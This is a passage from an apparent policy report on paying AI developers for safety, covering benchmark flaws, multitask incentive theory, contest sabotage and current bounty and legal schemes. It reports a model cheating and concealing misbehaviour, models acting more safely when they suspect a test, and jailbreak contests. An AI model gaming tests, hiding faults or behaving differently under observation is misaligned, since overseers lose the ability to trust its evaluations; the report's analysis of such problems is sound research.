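Some tests also reward the wrong thing. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 older models through four tests, three of which most of the models completed. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of what an AI agent did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its usual score takes little account of harmless records that the model gets right. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models with valid results. A developer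 could match that without doing any safety work. (A score that gives harmless and unsafe records equal weight would put the same program at 0.5, no better than guessing.)

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the safest AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three tests. The score depends on how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. On R-Judge, Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

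Wang and colleagues also found that models that did well on AgentHarm tended to do well on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The rank correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, though the range of uncertainty was wide. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so a designer who wanted to pay only for refusing such requests might have a usable measure.

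The designer could pay for improvement instead of comparing developers, but the choice of test would still matter. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that after extra training on maths problems, a Llama model was less harmful than the original according to one test and more harmful according to another. Depending on the test, the designer would have rewarded or penalised the same change.

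Developers are working on better ways to measure safety. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares simulated deployment with deliberately challenging prompts as ways to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. Among 13 categories of behavior whose frequency changed a lot, simulated deployment correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, and the challenging prompts in only seven. This is good evidence that developers can measure some safety outcomes before release. But a prize designer would need each contestant to run the simulation honestly on its own model, and a forecast of common faults may be of little use in predicting a rare catastrophe.

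### Paying for one part of the work

Even if a test accurately measures one kind of safety, a prize for doing well on it may make developers less safe, because they can move people and money away from safety work the test doesn't cover.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use teachers to illustrate the problem. Teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may teach more of the basic skills in the test and do less to encourage curiosity or clear writing. Critics of such schemes argue for a fixed salary instead, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show when that is better.

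In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and more effort on one makes effort on the others more costly. The worker does some work even without a bonus. If the employer can measure only one of two tasks, and the worker doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best incentive comes to

incentive for the measured task = its value − (value of the other task × amount of the other task displaced).

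Suppose tested and untested safety work each prevent $1 million of harm per unit, and each extra unit of tested work displaces 0.4 units of untested work. An extra unit of tested work then prevents $600,000 of harm on net, so the designer should reward it at $600,000 instead of $1 million. In the standard example with selfish developers, that means a prize spread of $12 million instead of $20 million. If tested work displaces untested work one for one, the best incentive is zero, which in a contest means two equal prizes.

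Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a job that is worth nothing if the worker neglects the unmeasured part. In their example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes a renovation on time but not how carefully the builder works. If the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes for the builder, any bonus for finishing on time draws all effort away from care, so a fixed fee is best. Safety work may have parts like this, since a model that refuses every dangerous request isn't safe if thieves can easily copy it and remove the safeguards.

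A developer may also improve an AI model's test results by hiding its faults. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior, but found it reassuring that these faults were visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse ones. It credited OpenAI with monitoring its models internally, sharing incidents with METR, and not training the model on its written reasoning, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions. If future models show far fewer faults, METR may become more worried, because the models may have learned to evade detection. The three practices METR credited would all lower a developer's chance of winning a prize for the fewest visible faults.

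Some models also notice when they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) gave hazardous tasks to models controlling simulated robots. When the reasoning of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suggested that it suspected a test, its actions were unsafe 24% of the time, compared with 39% otherwise. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, and in one case a model suspected a test but carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. An Anthropic safety report, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, provides more direct evidence. When researchers suppressed a model's internal representation of being tested, the model misbehaved moderately more often.

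A contest would cancel this effect if every model suspected tests equally often and reacted in the same way. But in *SayDo*, most of the episodes in which a model suspected a test came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2 showed no such suspicion. The designer might therefore reward one developer for a model that is better at recognising tests.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies besides weaker incentives. An employer can put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another, and offer strong incentives only in the first. For safety, a designer could pay specialist firms for the jailbreaks they find, and give developers a fixed grant for work that is hard to measure. The employer can also forbid activities that compete for the worker's time. A regulator that can't measure care might similarly require a minimum period between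 the end of training and release.

### Making the rival look worse

A developer can also win a contest by lowering its rival's score. In Grund and Sliwka's model of sabotage, each developer chooses an effort e and an amount of sabotage s, which costs it C_s(s) and lowers its rival's output by h_s(s). Only the difference between the two outputs decides who wins, so a unit taken off the rival's output is as useful as a unit added to one's own. Each developer therefore increases both activities until

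spread × (1 + α − β) × g(0) = C′(e) / h′(e) = C_s′(s) / h_s′(s).

When the prizes are fixed, envy raises both effort and sabotage, while compassion lowers both. Grund and Sliwka mention an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch in which people worked harder and sabotaged each other more than theory predicts for selfish contestants.

When the designer sets the prizes, envy no longer increases sabotage at a given level of effort. Under the equation, an effort of 1 always comes with the same amount of sabotage. Envious developers are more tempted to sabotage, but they need a smaller spread between prizes to reach that effort, which offsets the temptation. Sabotage still makes effort more expensive to induce, so the designer induces less effort.

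To put numbers on this, suppose sabotage costs five times as much as the same amount of effort. Each developer then commits one unit of sabotage for every five units of effort. By this report's own calculation, the designer's best choice of effort in the standard example would be:

| What sabotage does | Selfish developers | Inequity-averse developers |
|---|---|---|
| No sabotage is possible | 1.00 | 0.67 |
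| Lowers only the rival's score | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Makes the rival's system less safe | 0.67 | 0.39 |

The last row is Grund and Sliwka's case, in which sabotage destroys part of what the rival produces. An AI developer could do this by hiring away a rival's safety team just before an evaluation, or by keeping quiet about a weakness it knows both companies' models share. The middle row covers misleading complaints to the judges and campaigns to get a harmless incident counted as serious.

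Reporting a real flaw in a competitor's model can hurt the competitor's score, but it benefits the public if the competitor can fix the flaw before criminals use it. The designer could encourage both reporting and quick fixes by crediting the developer that reports a flaw and not penalising the one that fixes it quickly.

A threshold prize gives selfish developers no reason to sabotage each other, since one developer's failure doesn't help the other pass. An envious developer would still have a small reason to do so, because failing hurts less if the rival fails too.

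### Who gets paid for AI safety now?

As of late 2026, the best-known cash rewards go to people outside the companies. Gray Swan, an AI security firm, is running a contest with $300,000 in prizes for tricking AI agents with hidden instructions, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes. OpenAI has doubled the top reward in its Bio Bug Bounty to $50,000 and made the program permanent, NDTV reports. That reward is for finding a single technique that consistently gets past the model's safeguards on biology. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

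Both programs avoid some of the measurement problem, because a tester can demonstrate a successful attack. They could also help a designer compare developers. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, attackers broke some open-source models from Chinese companies within minutes but needed many hours to break models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But the time an attack takes depends on the attackers as well as the model. Kahn reports that fewer people now have both the skill and the desire to test frontier models, so a model might last longer just because fewer good attackers are trying.

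The sums are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $300,000 in about eight minutes and $50,000 in about 80 seconds. The sums are also far too small to redirect a developer's efforts. In the earlier calculation with a $10 billion commercial race, a safety prize had to exceed $1 billion to draw any effort.

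There appears to be no prize, grant or tax credit that pays frontier developers according to how safe their own models are, and nothing like the bonus that Bornstein and colleagues propose. (Ordinary tax relief for research may cover some safety work, but it depends on what a company spends and not on what it achieves.)

California came closer to offering a reward, in the form of legal protection. The first version of a bill called SB 813 would have let a state-approved private organization certify an AI model as safe. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the benefit to the developer as civil immunity for harm that a certified model caused. The summaries of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe a weaker protection. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care,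 unless the evidence showed otherwise.

Such a presumption would have worked like a threshold prize. Every developer that met the standard would have received it, so it would have created inequality among them only to the extent that some were more likely to be sued than others. It would have cost the state little, though injured people might have found it harder to win compensation. If the certifiers' tests had been poor, developers would have gained protection for safety work they hadn't done.

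Lawmakers removed the presumption before the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit. If somebody sues an audited developer, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A good audit might therefore help the developer in court, though this isn't guaranteed, and a bad one might help the other side. The law also specifies that the state doesn't endorse any AI system.

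The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a voluntary framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state has until 2028 to decide how organizations qualify as approved assessors. Developers may pay these assessors, but the fee can't depend on the result. This removes one reason to overrate a client, though it also leaves assessors without the financial reward for thoroughness that Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentives would provide. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive, but it doesn't reward the developers they audit.
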